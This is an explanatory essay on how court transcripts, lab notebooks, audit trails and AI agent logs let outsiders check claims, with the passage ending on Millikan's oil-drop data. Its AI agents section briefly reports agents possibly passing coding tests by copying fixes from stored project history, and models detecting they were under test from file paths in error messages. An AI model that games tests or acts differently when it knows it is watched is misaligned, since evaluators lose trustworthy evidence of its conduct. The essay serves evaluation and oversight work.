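# Replayable records: how lab notebooks, court transcripts and audit logs let outsiders check claims, and how AI systems can be documented the same way

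## What a replayable record is and why outsiders need one

A replayable record is complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct what someone did and what information they acted on and, where possible, to do it again. Court transcripts, laboratory notebooks, auditors' files and aircraft flight recorder data are all meant to allow this, with varying success. In each case, a person who was not present has to test a claim by a person who was. The record keeper is the person, firm or machine that makes or holds the record. The checker is the outside party who tests a claim against it, such as an appeal court or an accident investigator. Logs of AI systems are the newest kind of record that people want to use this way.

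### A cut in home care

Ethel Jacobs of West Helena, Arkansas, was 90 and bedridden, with advanced dementia and a feeding tube. The state paid for aides to look after her while her son was at work. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services changed how it set hours of care, and hers fell from 46 a week to 35, as her lawyers recounted in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). Before the change, a nurse asked more than 280 questions and used her own judgement to set the hours. Afterwards the nurse still asked the questions, but a set of algorithms sorted each person into one of 23 groups, which determined their hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide to fighting the cuts.

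Suppose a checker has only the result, 35 hours. She can compare it with the earlier 46 and say that it seems low for a woman who cannot get out of bed. But she cannot tell whether it came from a wrong answer on the form, a fault in the software or the correct application of a rule that allows few hours.

Adding an explanation from after the event may not help the checker. Arkansas's explanation was that the old system invited favouritism and the new assessment was "much more objective", in the words of a spokesperson quoted in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan. This could be true of the programme as a whole and still give the checker no information about Jacobs. A letter about Jacobs's own case would be better, but its author would already know which number needed defending, and a fluent writer can justify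 a wrong number about as easily as a right one.

A record from the day of the assessment would hold the nurse's entries, the software version, the group the software assigned and the table that turns groups into hours. With it, the checker could go through the answers with Jacobs's son, then work through the sorting rules to see whether those answers lead to that group. Something like this second check took place at the trial in October 2016, when Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who invented the algorithms, found that the state's software had put Jacobs in a less severe category than the right one.

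That account of the software comes from the winning side's press release. The written judgment in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2016) does not mention the fault, and the judge gave his reasons aloud in court. Jacobs won because the state had not given her proper notice of the change. She lost her separate claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards.

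The answers themselves can also be wrong, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal it. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* describes the case of Susan Browne in Nebraska, who was away for breast cancer treatment when an assessor came to score the needs of her two disabled sons. The family then lost funding, and she asked for a copy of the assessment. She told the reporters that more than half of the answers did not match her sons' needs: the form had both men eating and using the bathroom with minimal supervision, when they need constant help with both.

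Even Browne's copy was limited, since it held what the assessor entered, not what the caregivers said in the interview. In Britain, audio recording is now standard practice for all telephone and face-to-face assessments, with a right to opt out, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Health assessments* (2013), a guidance page last updated in June 2026. Claimants previously had to ask for a recording, and only 3% did, according to Benefits and Work's *All PIP and WCA assessments to be recorded from today*. The old rules probably explain some of that, because claimants had to arrange a recording before they had a decision to dispute. JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, notes in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* that the request had to reach the assessment company in advance, and that claimants for one of the main disability benefits had to bring their own equipment.

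### Tracing, reconstruction and re-run

A replayable record lets people trace, reconstruct and re-run past work. Tracing means finding out who did what and when, such as which nurse asked the questions, who approved the software, and whether anyone changed an answer later. The audit trail is the part of the record that holds this information. Reconstructing means working out what happened, in what order, and what people knew at the time. Re-running means repeating a computation or analysis from its recorded inputs to see whether the result is the same.

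A record can serve one of these uses well and another hardly at all. An audio recording lets a checker reconstruct an interview, but nobody can hold the same interview again. Anyone with a computer can repeat the sorting from a file of 280 answers and a copy of the program, but doing so doesn't show who typed the answers or whether they were true.

A re-run also doesn't prove that the software is correct. If a checker feeds Jacobs's answers into the same faulty software, it will return the same wrong group every time. To find the fault, she has to compare what the program does with what its designers meant it to do, so she needs the written rules as well as the program.

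### Why the record keeper's word is not enough

An agency knows far more than the person asking it what happened, which is one reason not to rely on its answer, even though doing so would be easier. Idaho introduced its own formula for disability funding around 2011, and some people's allotments dropped by as much as 42%. When they asked how the state had calculated the new figures, it refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The local branch of the American Civil Liberties Union sued in 2012. According to IHPI, it came out only in court that the state had built the formula on deeply flawed data, throwing most of it away and using the rest. Internal appeals had not helped, because the officials who heard them did not understand the formula either.

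Fries, the inventor of the Arkansas algorithms, doesn't think outsiders need to understand how they work. He told the same reporter that his washing machine isn't simple and that at some point "you're going to have to trust me". He is partly right, since few people inspect a washing machine's workings before using it. But its owner can see whether the clothes come out clean. Jacobs's son had no similar way to tell whether 35 was the right number of hours, and when people can't check a result, they can only check the process that produced it.

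The keeper also has a stake in the answer. An agency that admits an error may have to restore the money, perhaps to thousands of other people as well. Even without lying, officials can skew the answer by searching harder for reasons why they were right. Claimants have a stake too, and a good record constrains them just as much.

The trial came almost ten months after the new system began, and no nurse could reliably recall one answer out of 280 after that long. Hindsight can also distort memory. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the odds of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had since happened.

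The agency also makes the record, which is a problem. Contemporaneous entries, which are written when the event happens, help because a nurse does not yet know which of her answers will matter, so she has little reason to skew any particular one. She might still skew all of them if her employer rewards low scores, and recording them promptly doesn't prevent that.

### Hearings, sticks and absent witnesses

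People faced these difficulties long before computers or widespread literacy. The word "audit" comes from the Latin *audire*, to hear, because in a medieval English audit a steward or sheriff gave his account aloud and auditors questioned him. At the royal Exchequer, officials moved counters across a chequered cloth as the sheriff accounted for his county, so that he could follow the calculation. Clerks wrote the results on parchment rolls, and the oldest surviving roll covers the year 1129–30.

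When someone paid money into the Exchequer, an official recorded the amount by cutting notches across a stick, broad ones for large sums and thin ones for pence, then split the stick lengthwise through the notches. The payer kept one half and the Exchequer kept the other. If either side added a notch, the halves no longer matched. The payer was in effect an outside witness, a party beyond the record keeper's control who holds a copy or fingerprint of the record so that later changes can be detected.

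Courts began keeping written records at about the same time. M. T. Clanchy explains in *From Memory to Written Record* (1979) that in the twelfth century to "record" something meant to bear oral witness to it, and a court's record was its members' spoken testimony. The oldest surviving plea rolls of the English royal courts date from 1194, and manor courts kept rolls by the middle of the next century. A manor's roll showed who held which piece of land. Tenants came to hold their land by a copy of the entry, which they could produce if the lord's steward remembered the arrangement differently. The modern rule that appeal judges work from the trial record has its distant origin in rolls like these.

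Robert Boyle published his air-pump experiments in 1660 for readers who had not seen them, at a time when very few people could afford such a pump. He described the trials at great length, including the failures, and printed an engraving of the apparatus. In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer call the effect "virtual witnessing": readers form such a full picture of the experiment that they can judge it without attending or repeating it. Shapin and Schaffer also traced the handful of other pumps from that decade and argued that the text alone was not enough to build one, and that it helped greatly to have seen a pump at work. Readers could therefore use Boyle's reports to reconstruct what he had done, but the reports were little help in re-running the experiments.

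### What archivists ask of a record

Archivists have since put the requirements into a records management standard, ISO 15489-1 (International Organization for Standardization, 2016), which lists four properties.

A record is authentic if it is what it purports to be and the stated author made it at the stated time. Without authenticity, a form that someone filled in after the appeal began could pass for the original. Courts test authenticity through witnesses who can say where a document has been or experts who examine it.

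Reliability means a reader can trust the contents as a full and accurate account of the facts. A genuine form can still be unreliable because its answers are false, which is Browne's complaint. Under the standard, people with direct knowledge, or the systems that routinely do the work, should create the record at the time or soon afterwards.

A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered, and any authorised change is visible and traceable. Without integrity, the keeper can change the record in their own favour once a dispute has started. To protect integrity, the Exchequer used split sticks, and computer systems use hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the data.

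A record is usable if people can find, retrieve, present and interpret it within a reasonable time. A record that is stored safely but isn't usable may not help anyone.

A slip of paper that reads "Jacobs, 35 hours", with the right signature and date, could arguably have all four properties, and it would have been useless to her. The properties concern whether a checker can trust and use what is in a record, not how much should be in it. ISO leaves that to each organisation's analysis of its activities, risks and legal duties. For AI, how much to record is far from settled. *Navigating accountability* (Cameron, Franks and colleagues, 2025) examines laws and frameworks from the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Singapore. It reports that they clearly described activities that imply keeping records, but that it was often difficult to identify which documents would make up a sufficient set.

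### The same problem with AI agents

Among AI systems, agents raise the problem most sharply. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, define an agent as a system that pursues goals in complex environments, planning and acting with little human input. An agent is built around a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text that produces new text in response to its input. The model runs in a loop. At each step it writes text, which often includes a tool call, a request for other software to do something such as search the web, edit a file or run a program. The model then receives the result and begins the next step, and the loop can run for a handful of steps or for thousands.

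Ordinary software runs this loop. Engineers call the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model the scaffold. In a test, another layer called the harness hosts the agent, tracks its calls to the model and grades the outcome. Many models also write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It can be very informative, but it isn't guaranteed to describe how the model actually reached its answer.

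An agent log is the full record of one run: instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" more broadly, for any record that comes from using an AI system, including timestamps and error codes.

Outsiders checking an AI agent's work face a problem similar to that of Jacobs's checker. Published results usually show only whether the agent passed or failed each test task. An agent that passes by fixing a software bug may have worked out the fix or copied it from the project's stored history, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that the score cannot distinguish the two. Outsiders could ask the agent afterwards how it found the fix, but its reply would be another after-the-fact explanation, whereas the log would show whether it had opened the history.

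Reconstructing what an agent had in front of it can still be laborious, because its instructions may come partly from the test, partly from the scaffold and partly from the company that supplies the model. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, even the error messages gave models a clue that they were being tested, because the messages displayed file paths containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered this only later, according to Dubois and colleagues, and could not have done so from logs that left out error messages.

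A re-run is even harder, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and two runs from the same starting point can diverge within a few steps. The Arkansas software, by contrast, would presumably sort the same answers into the same group each time. Rebuilding the language model itself would take much more. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, quotes one commenter's view of the minimum a developer should keep for this purpose: the training data, the model's design, its settings and starting values, the training schedule, and the seed used to generate random numbers.

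## Court transcripts and the rule that appeals are decided on the record

A court can order a new trial but can't repeat the first one, because by then the witnesses have heard each other's evidence and the lawyers know which questions went badly. Appeal judges therefore have to reconstruct the first trial to decide whether it went wrong, and they depend on a transcript for what people said. American law has detailed rules on how court reporters make the transcript, how the parties correct it and what they can use if there isn't one.

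### From speech to a certified transcript

Most American court reporters capture speech on a stenotype, a machine that takes down sounds in a phonetic code at more than 200 words a minute. They translate the code into ordinary text, as Alger explains in *More Than What Meets the Ear* (2021). Other reporters, called voice writers, speak into a microphone inside a mask, repeating every word they hear in court and adding formatting commands, and speech recognition software produces the text, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Humans, machines or nothing* (2026). Federal courts and many state courts can also make an audio recording, which someone types up if a party needs it.

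Court reporters use some judgement in producing a transcript. Alger writes that lawyers and judges expect reporters to "clean up" speech they consider ungrammatical, so a reporter may replace a dialect phrase with what she takes to be its standard equivalent. Readers of the transcript cannot tell that she has done so.

The federal statute on court reporting, published by GovInfo, requires the reporter to certify the original notes or recording and file them with the clerk, who must keep them for at least ten years. Under the same statute (OpenJurist, *28 USC 753*), courts presume that a certified transcript is correct unless someone shows otherwise, and anyone may inspect the original notes free of charge. Some courts ask for more, such as the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, which says its reporters file their audio as well as their shorthand.

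A court reporter's original notes are useful because the reporter can misread them when preparing the transcript. In a federal trial in the 1960s, the transcript of a detective's evidence contained the words "where Bob". The reporter checked his notes, which were indistinct, and told the judge that the detective had said "whereupon". The judge agreed to tell the jury and gave the lawyers more time for their closing speeches, but refused a mistrial. The defence argued on appeal that the correction violated the statute. The appeal court disagreed, because a transcript that is presumed correct can still be proved wrong (*United States v. Carter*, OpenJurist).

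Rule 10 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure determines what the judges will see when someone appeals a federal case. The Second Circuit's *FRAP 10. The Record On Appeal* lists the papers and exhibits filed at trial, the transcript and the clerk's docket entries. The party appealing has 14 days to order the parts of the transcript it thinks necessary, and it normally pays for them. If it argues that the evidence does not support a finding, it has to include all the testimony relevant to that finding, not just the parts that help its case. The other side can ask for further parts.

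If the parties disagree about whether the record shows what really happened, the trial court decides. If someone has left out or misstated something important by mistake, the parties can agree on a correction, or the trial court or appeals court can make one. These corrections bring the record closer to the trial that took place, so a party cannot use them to add a witness it forgot to call.

When no transcript exists, Rule 10 lets the party appealing write a statement of the evidence from the best available means, "including the appellant's recollection". The other side then has 14 days to object, and the trial judge settles the final version. The statement is a poor substitute for a transcript because everyone involved already knows who won and which points will decide the appeal.

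California has a similar procedure. In *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2026) called it cumbersome and said its well-known shortcomings ruled it out as a systematic replacement for a verbatim record. It can still fill smaller gaps. In one earlier case she cites, the court considered such statements for more than 100 unreported conversations between the judge and the lawyers.

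### Why appeal judges look only at the record

Appeal judges presume that the trial court was right, and the party appealing has to show from the record that it was not. Alger quotes a lawyers' maxim, "if it is not in the record, it did not happen." A missing transcript therefore hurts the party appealing, usually the one who lost at trial. Guerrero explains that if the record doesn't contain enough for judges to assess a claim of error, they reject the claim.

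Appeals are decided on the record because an appeal court's main job is to find errors by the trial court, and a judge has not erred by ignoring evidence that nobody showed her. If parties could introduce new evidence on appeal, they could hold something back, lose, and try again before different judges. Robins Kaplan, an American law firm, describes this as moving the goalposts. The other side would also have had no chance to cross-examine any new witness. The rule sometimes keeps out true and important facts. Parties who discover such facts later generally have to ask the trial court to reopen the case.

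Even a perfect transcript leaves out a witness's tone, pauses and expression, which is one reason appeal judges defer to the trial judge who heard the witness. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), Phyllis Anderson was the only woman among eight applicants to run a North Carolina town's recreation programme. The trial judge found that the town had rejected her because she was a woman. An appeals court read the same record differently and reversed him. The US Supreme Court restored his finding, holding that if the evidence supports two views, a trial judge who chooses one of them has not clearly erred. It added that only the trial judge can observe the variations in demeanour and tone that affect whether listeners believe a witness.

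Psychologists have found reasons to doubt that demeanour is good evidence of honesty. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled results from more than 24,000 people, who told lies from truths correctly about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most of these people were not judges hearing days of evidence, so the figure may not apply exactly to trials. But the Supreme Court also had other reasons for deferring to trial judges. They have more practice at finding facts, and a second full review takes a lot of court resources and probably adds little accuracy. Those reasons would still apply if appeal judges could watch the whole trial on video.

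Appeals depend so heavily on transcripts that the right to appeal may be worth very little to someone who cannot pay for a transcript. Illinois convicted Judson Griffin and James Crenshaw of armed robbery in the 1950s. They could appeal, but a full review of the trial required a transcript, and the state gave free ones only to defendants sentenced to death. Both men said they were too poor to buy one.

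In *Griffin v. Illinois* (1956) the Supreme Court ruled for the defendants. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said there could be no equal justice if the kind of trial a man got depended on his money. He wrote that the Constitution didn't require Illinois to offer appeals, but that a state that offered them couldn't exclude people for being poor. He left states free to use another method in place of a full stenographic transcript, as long as it allowed adequate review.

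The court later extended this principle to some civil cases. In *M.L.B. v. S.L.J.* (1996), a Mississippi mother wanted to appeal a judgment that ended her parental rights, and the state required her to pay $2,352.36 in advance for preparing the record. The justices held that the state could not make her appeal depend on her ability to pay. But they treated the case as exceptional, and most civil litigants have no federal right to a free transcript.

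### Agencies and reasons given afterwards

Courts apply a similar rule when someone challenges a federal agency's decision. They look at the material the agency had when it decided and judge the decision by the reasons the agency gave then, so its lawyers can't make up for a bad explanation by offering a better one later.

This second part comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was supervising the reorganisation of a utility company whose managers had bought shares while the plans were under review. The commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other holders, relying on court decisions about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't forbid the purchases. In court the commission also defended its order by citing its own experience of reorganisations,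 but the justices refused to consider that argument because the commission had not based its order on it.

The commission took the case back, reached the same result on the basis of its experience, and won in 1947. The first ruling served a purpose despite the four-year delay, because Congress had given the decision to the commissioners, and nobody knew whether they would adopt the new reason until they did. The rule also gives officials an incentive to write down proper reasons when they decide, since courts will ignore better ones offered later.

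*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a plan, later abandoned, to run a six-lane motorway through a park in Memphis. By law the transportation secretary could approve it only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. He approved it without making formal findings on this, and the government defended the decision with sworn statements that officials had prepared for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected these as after-the-fact justifications and ordered a review of the full record the secretary had when he decided. Because he had left no findings, it said the trial court could question the officials involved.

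Two years later, in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the court limited such questioning. A federal banking official had rejected an application for a new bank in South Carolina in a brief letter, and an appeals court had ordered a fresh trial on whether the town needed one. The Supreme Court reversed that order and held that judges should use the existing record instead of making a new one. If an agency's explanation is too short to review, judges can ask it to explain further, but they must still judge the decision by the finding the agency made at the time.

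The Trump administration ended a programme that protected some young immigrants from deportation. When a court found the explanation inadequate, a new homeland security secretary wrote a memo with additional reasons. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court held that she could either elaborate on the original reasons or make a new decision with new ones. It treated her memo as an attempt to elaborate and disregarded the reasons that were not part of the original decision.

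A weakness of these rules is that the agency compiles the record. A selective record can make a decision look better founded than it was, and judges normally presume that officials compiled it properly.

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. In June he added a memo to the record in which he admitted that he had begun considering the question soon after taking office and had asked whether the Justice Department would support it. The states and organisations suing him argued that the record was still incomplete. The government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, and the trial judge also ordered officials to testify.

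This material showed that Ross had wanted the question from the start. His staff looked for another agency that would request it and approached immigration officials first. Ross eventually contacted the attorney general himself.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts and four colleagues held that Ross's choice was reasonable on the evidence about the census. Roberts then joined the other four justices in holding that the voting rights explanation was "contrived", and they sent the decision back to the Commerce Department. The administration soon dropped the citizenship question. If the court had seen only the original record, it would probably have upheld Ross's choice. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the court had never before struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere.

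The *Chenery* rule prevents an agency from changing its reason later, but not from giving a false one at the start. Emails and drafts exposed Ross because his staff had written them while still working out what to do.

### How often transcripts are wrong

*Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested how accurately court reporters in Philadelphia transcribe African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. For example, "he be working" means that he usually works, while "he working" means that he is working now.

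Twenty-seven working reporters took part, a third of the city's official pool. Nine native speakers had recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. Each reporter heard every sentence twice, at high volume, followed by ten seconds of silence, and then transcribed it. This gave 2,241 transcriptions. The reporters said the sound was better than they were used to in court.

The court reporters got 82.9% of the words right on average, although their certification requires 95%. In their summary of the study, Jones and Kalbfeld report that none reached that standard and that only 59.5% of the sentences were entirely correct. In 31% of the transcriptions, errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where they did it.

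Some of the errors are obvious, as when a reporter turned "Mark sister friend been got married" into "Wallets is the friend big". But another reporter turned "he don't be in that neighborhood" into "We going to be in this neighborhood", which reads like something a witness might say. It changes a statement that a man is not usually in the neighborhood into a plan for a group to go there.

The researchers also asked the reporters to put each sentence into standard English, and the reporters did so correctly only a third of the time. Some transcribed every word correctly and still misunderstood the sentence. Black reporters didn't do significantly better than white ones, and experience made no significant difference either.

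The test was easier than court in some ways, since nobody talked over the speakers. But it was also harder, because the researchers chose sentences to include features of the dialect, and the reporters heard them without the rest of the testimony and couldn't ask anyone to repeat them. The error rate for a whole trial could therefore be much lower. But the certification standard is not very demanding. If 5% of words were wrong and the mistakes fell at random, about one in three eight-word sentences would contain one.

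Jones and colleagues compared the reporters with their certification standard. Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, compares private services' transcriptions of Black English and standard American English. Courts and lawyers use these services regularly. Both human transcribers and AI made more mistakes on Black English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in ways that mattered legally. Walker also notes a lack of independent accuracy checks, so courts mostly don't know how often the services are wrong.

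### Speech recognition

The Marshall Project's *In Court, Where Are Siri and Alexa?* (2019) reported that speech recognition struggled with conversation, though the technology has improved a great deal since then. Gerald Friedland, a computer scientist, told the reporter that people talking to each other were much harder for software to process than people talking to a machine. Voice writing avoids part of this problem because the software processes only one trained speaker, close to the microphone. The voice writer still has to understand the witness, though, and software can't correct a word she has misheard and repeated.

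Automatic transcription can also introduce errors. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used speech recognition system, on recordings of people with and without a language disorder. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. They ran the tests in 2023, and later systems may well do this less. But 1% could still be serious in a long hearing, and invented sentences can be fluent enough that a reader has no reason to question them.

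### Hearings with no record at all

In 2023 a woman in California asked a court for a restraining order against her husband, and the court refused. She had said he dragged her from a car and pushed her against a concrete wall, and had brought photographs of her bruises. The Family Violence Appellate Project, a charity, told her it found her credible but couldn't help her appeal, because no court reporter had been present and so there was no evidence of a legal error. Law360's *How A Calif. Ruling May Ease Court Reporter Shortage Effect* describes her case and cites figures from the state's Judicial Council showing that more than 3 million family, probate and larger civil hearings in California, about seven in ten, took place without a verbatim record between April 2023 and March 2026.

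The state had too few reporters available for these hearings, and its law prohibited courts from recording most of them electronically, even though all or nearly all courtrooms in Los Angeles already had recording equipment. People could hire a private reporter, but this can cost more than $3,000 per hearing, according to CalMatters' *No court reporter?* (2026). The state's Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that courts must provide an official reporter on request to people who couldn't afford a private one. But often none was available when they arrived, and they had to either wait, sometimes for months, or go ahead without a record.

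The charity and another legal aid group sued four county courts, and on August 10, 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in their favour. Guerrero wrote that a court must provide a verbatim record to anyone who asks for one and can't afford a private reporter, and must record the hearing if it has no reporter. She based this on judges' long-standing power to make exceptions for poor litigants, so she did not have to decide whether the ban was unconstitutional. The ruling covers every county, but criminal trials and some civil hearings still need a human reporter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After more than a million hearings without a transcript* (2026).

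Court reporters' organisations had opposed the change, saying courts could hire more reporters. The number of new licences rose from 37 in 2021 to 359 in 2025, according to a Los Angeles reporters' association quoted in Davis Vanguard's *California Supreme Court Decision Raises Questions about Electronic Recordings* (2026). But Law360 reports that trial courts hired the equivalent of nearly 382 full-time reporters between January 2023 and March 2026 and lost almost as many, for a net gain of 15.5 posts.

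The organisations also argued that recordings are worse than a reporter's work. In statements to the court, reporters and a family lawyer said that microphones missed some speakers, long stretches were unintelligible and the staff watching the equipment had other duties. KALW's *California Supreme Court rules that courts must allow electronic recordings of hearings* (2026) explains that a reporter can interrupt to ask what someone said and is legally accountable for the transcript. Guerrero did not decide which method was better, because the people in this case had been getting neither, but she wrote that a recording was "better than no record at all".

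### Keeping the audio

Courts can use both a reporter and a recording, with the transcript for everyday reading and the audio for settling disputes about the transcript. In 1983 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, published a comparison of the two methods in a dozen courts. The Center concluded that audio recording could produce an accurate record at lower cost if courts managed it properly.

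The case of Rachel Jeantel shows how a recording can help check a transcript. She was a friend of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager whom George Zimmerman shot dead in Florida in 2012, and she testified at Zimmerman's trial. Lawyers confronted her with a certified transcript of her earlier deposition, and she denied having said what was in it. Her denial could be checked only because the deposition had also been taped. Jones later listened to the tape and concluded that she was right, as did two other linguists, John Rickford and Sharese King.

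Recordings can fail as well. A lawyer writing in the Daily Journal found that the transcript of a digitally recorded deposition was missing 55 pages, at least an hour of testimony. The text read so smoothly that someone who hadn't been there wouldn't have noticed the gap. An amended transcript was to include the pages, so the missing testimony had presumably survived on the recording. If the microphone had failed, the testimony could not have been recovered from the recording.

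Most appeal judges prefer reading a transcript to listening to a recording, which can take as long as the trial itself. Nevada's appeal courts will accept an official recording if they need it to decide an issue, but not in place of a transcript, according to Nevada Courts. Kentucky has gone further and uses video as the official record of many trials. Where a transcript is still necessary, someone has to pay for it. In *California's court recording mandate leaves questions unanswered*, Moghtaderi (2026) raises affordability as one of the questions about the new ruling.

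A bigger limitation is that the audio helps only if somebody suspects an error and can understand what they hear. The Philadelphia reporters made their mistakes while listening to clear recordings, played twice. In *United States v. Arnold* (2007), a federal appeal, a woman had told an emergency operator "he finna shoot me" on a recorded call. One judge argued that without an "is" or "was" nobody could tell whether she meant the present or the past. Jones and Kalbfeld reply that speakers of African American English can leave out "is" in such a sentence but not "was", so she meant that he was about to shoot her.

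Courts should still keep the audio. It costs little where the equipment is already installed, and it is the only way to check a transcript against what was said. But courts also need listeners who understand the dialect better. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the researchers wanted certification to test court reporters on it. Jones has also helped a company develop training for transcribers, so he has an interest in that remedy. A cheaper step would be to let court reporters ask when they don't understand. Jones and Kalbfeld say courts officially encourage this but strongly discourage it in practice.

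## Laboratory notebooks and writing things down as they happen

A court pays a reporter with no stake in the case to take down what people say, but scientists mostly keep their own records and often want an experiment to come out a particular way. The usual rules for laboratory notebooks limit what they can change later without leaving a trace.

### What each rule prevents

The classic notebook has bound pages with printed numbers. A scientist can't remove an unwelcome result without leaving a gap in the numbers, or slip in a new page later, as she could with a ring binder. In its 2018 guidance to drug makers on data integrity, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly says that if one office issues all the notebooks, stamped and numbered, inspectors can easily spot missing pages and unofficial notebooks. Many laboratories also have scientists rule a line through blank space at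 the foot of a page so that nobody can fill it in later.

Scientists write in ink because it is hard to erase. To correct an entry, they draw a single line through it, leave the old figure legible, and initial and date the change. Suppose a scientist changes a mouse's recorded weight from 31 grams to 21. If she dated the correction the same afternoon, she probably misread the scale. If she made it three weeks later, after learning which mice had received the drug, a checker will want to know why. Correction fluid would have hidden the difference between these cases, leaving an honest scientist unable to show that her correction was innocent.

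Dates show whether a prediction came before or after the result. A scientist can write a false date, but to backdate an entry in a bound book she also needs a blank page in the right place. Backdating is harder still if a colleague with no part in the work reads, signs and dates the page, because the colleague can later confirm that it existed on that day. Cryptographic timestamps can now do much the same for digital files.

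Scientists should also write directly in the notebook instead of on scraps of paper that they copy up later. Copying introduces errors and gives them a chance to leave out a bad run.

A cheat can still write an invented number in ink on the correct page, but she has to do it before she knows which details a critic will later compare with order forms or a colleague's notes.

### Patent disputes

Many of these habits, especially witnessing, owe a lot to American patent law. For most of its history the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, while other countries gave it to the first to file an application. When two parties claimed the same invention, the Patent Office had to determine who had thought of it first, who had first made it work, and whether the one with the earlier idea had kept working on it. Courts would not accept an inventor's word alone for these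 dates, so companies told their researchers to have a witness sign each page as "read and understood".

In November 1957 Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia University, wrote down a design for a laser and took his notebook to a notary. He wrongly believed that he needed a working model before he could apply for a patent, so he didn't apply until April 1959. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had applied in July 1958. In *Gould v. Schawlow* (1966), an appeals court ruled against Gould because he had not proved that he worked diligently on the invention in the months before he applied. The notary's stamp could help prove when he had the idea, but not that he had kept working on it. He won other laser patents years later.

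A witness's signature on a notebook page proves less than many scientists probably assume. In *Hahn v. Wong* (1989), two colleagues swore that they had read and understood an inventor's notebook pages by a certain date. The court held that this showed only that the pages existed by then, and that the inventor needed independent evidence, such as testimony from a colleague who had watched them, to show that the experiments had taken place.

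For patent applications from March 16, 2013 onwards, the United States gives priority to the first inventor to file. Notebooks can still help show who contributed to an invention or whether a rival took the idea from someone else, but the date of invention rarely matters now. The old law still covers older applications, so in 2025 a federal appeals court was still ruling on who invented a form of CRISPR gene editing, a dispute that depended partly on notebooks and emails from 2012. The change removed a commercial reason to have pages witnessed, though academic scientists with no plans to patent anything never had much commercial reason to do so.

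### ALCOA and the electronic audit trail

Laboratories that test drugs and chemicals for regulators have to keep good records whether or not they want patents. In the 1970s federal investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which ran safety tests for many manufacturers, had faked results, and in 1983 a jury convicted three of its former officials. In 1978 the FDA issued rules that turned notebook customs into law. Staff had to record data directly, promptly and legibly in ink, and sign and date each entry. If they changed an entry, they had to leave the original readable and give a reason.

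Stan Woollen, an FDA official, later summarized such requirements with the acronym ALCOA. Data should be attributable to the person who recorded them, legible, contemporaneous, original (the first recording or a true copy) and accurate. Regulators have since added that data should be complete, consistent, enduring and available. Completeness matters because a laboratory could otherwise keep accurate records of the tests that passed and throw away those that failed.

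Computers made the paper rules inadequate, since someone can overwrite a number in a file without leaving a visible trace. In 1997 the FDA responded with a regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, that requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" showing when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. The system must preserve the earlier value, and the company must let inspectors copy the audit trail and keep it for at least as long as the record. An electronic signature must come with the signer's name, the time and the signature's meaning, such as review or approval.

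An electronic audit trail is better than ink in one respect, because the software records a change whether or not the person making it wants it recorded. But if five analysts share a password, the trail can't show which of them changed a result, and an analyst with administrator powers may be able to switch the trail off or reset the clock. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA tells drug makers not to share logins and recommends giving administrator powers to people who aren't responsible for the data. An audit trail also starts only when data enter the system, so an analyst who weighs a sample by hand, dislikes the result and weighs it again can type in the second figure and leave out the first.

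In 2003 the FDA retreated somewhat, saying it would use discretion in enforcing several parts of the regulation, including the audit trail requirements. Companies still had to meet the record-keeping duties in the FDA's other rules.

### Millikan's missing drops

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by timing charged oil drops as they rose and fell between two metal plates. A rival in Vienna, Felix Ehrenhaft, claimed to have found charges smaller than an electron's, so it mattered whether Millikan had left out any awkward results. In his 1913 paper, Millikan reported 58 drops and wrote that they were not a selected group but "all of the drops experimented upon during 60 consecutive days".

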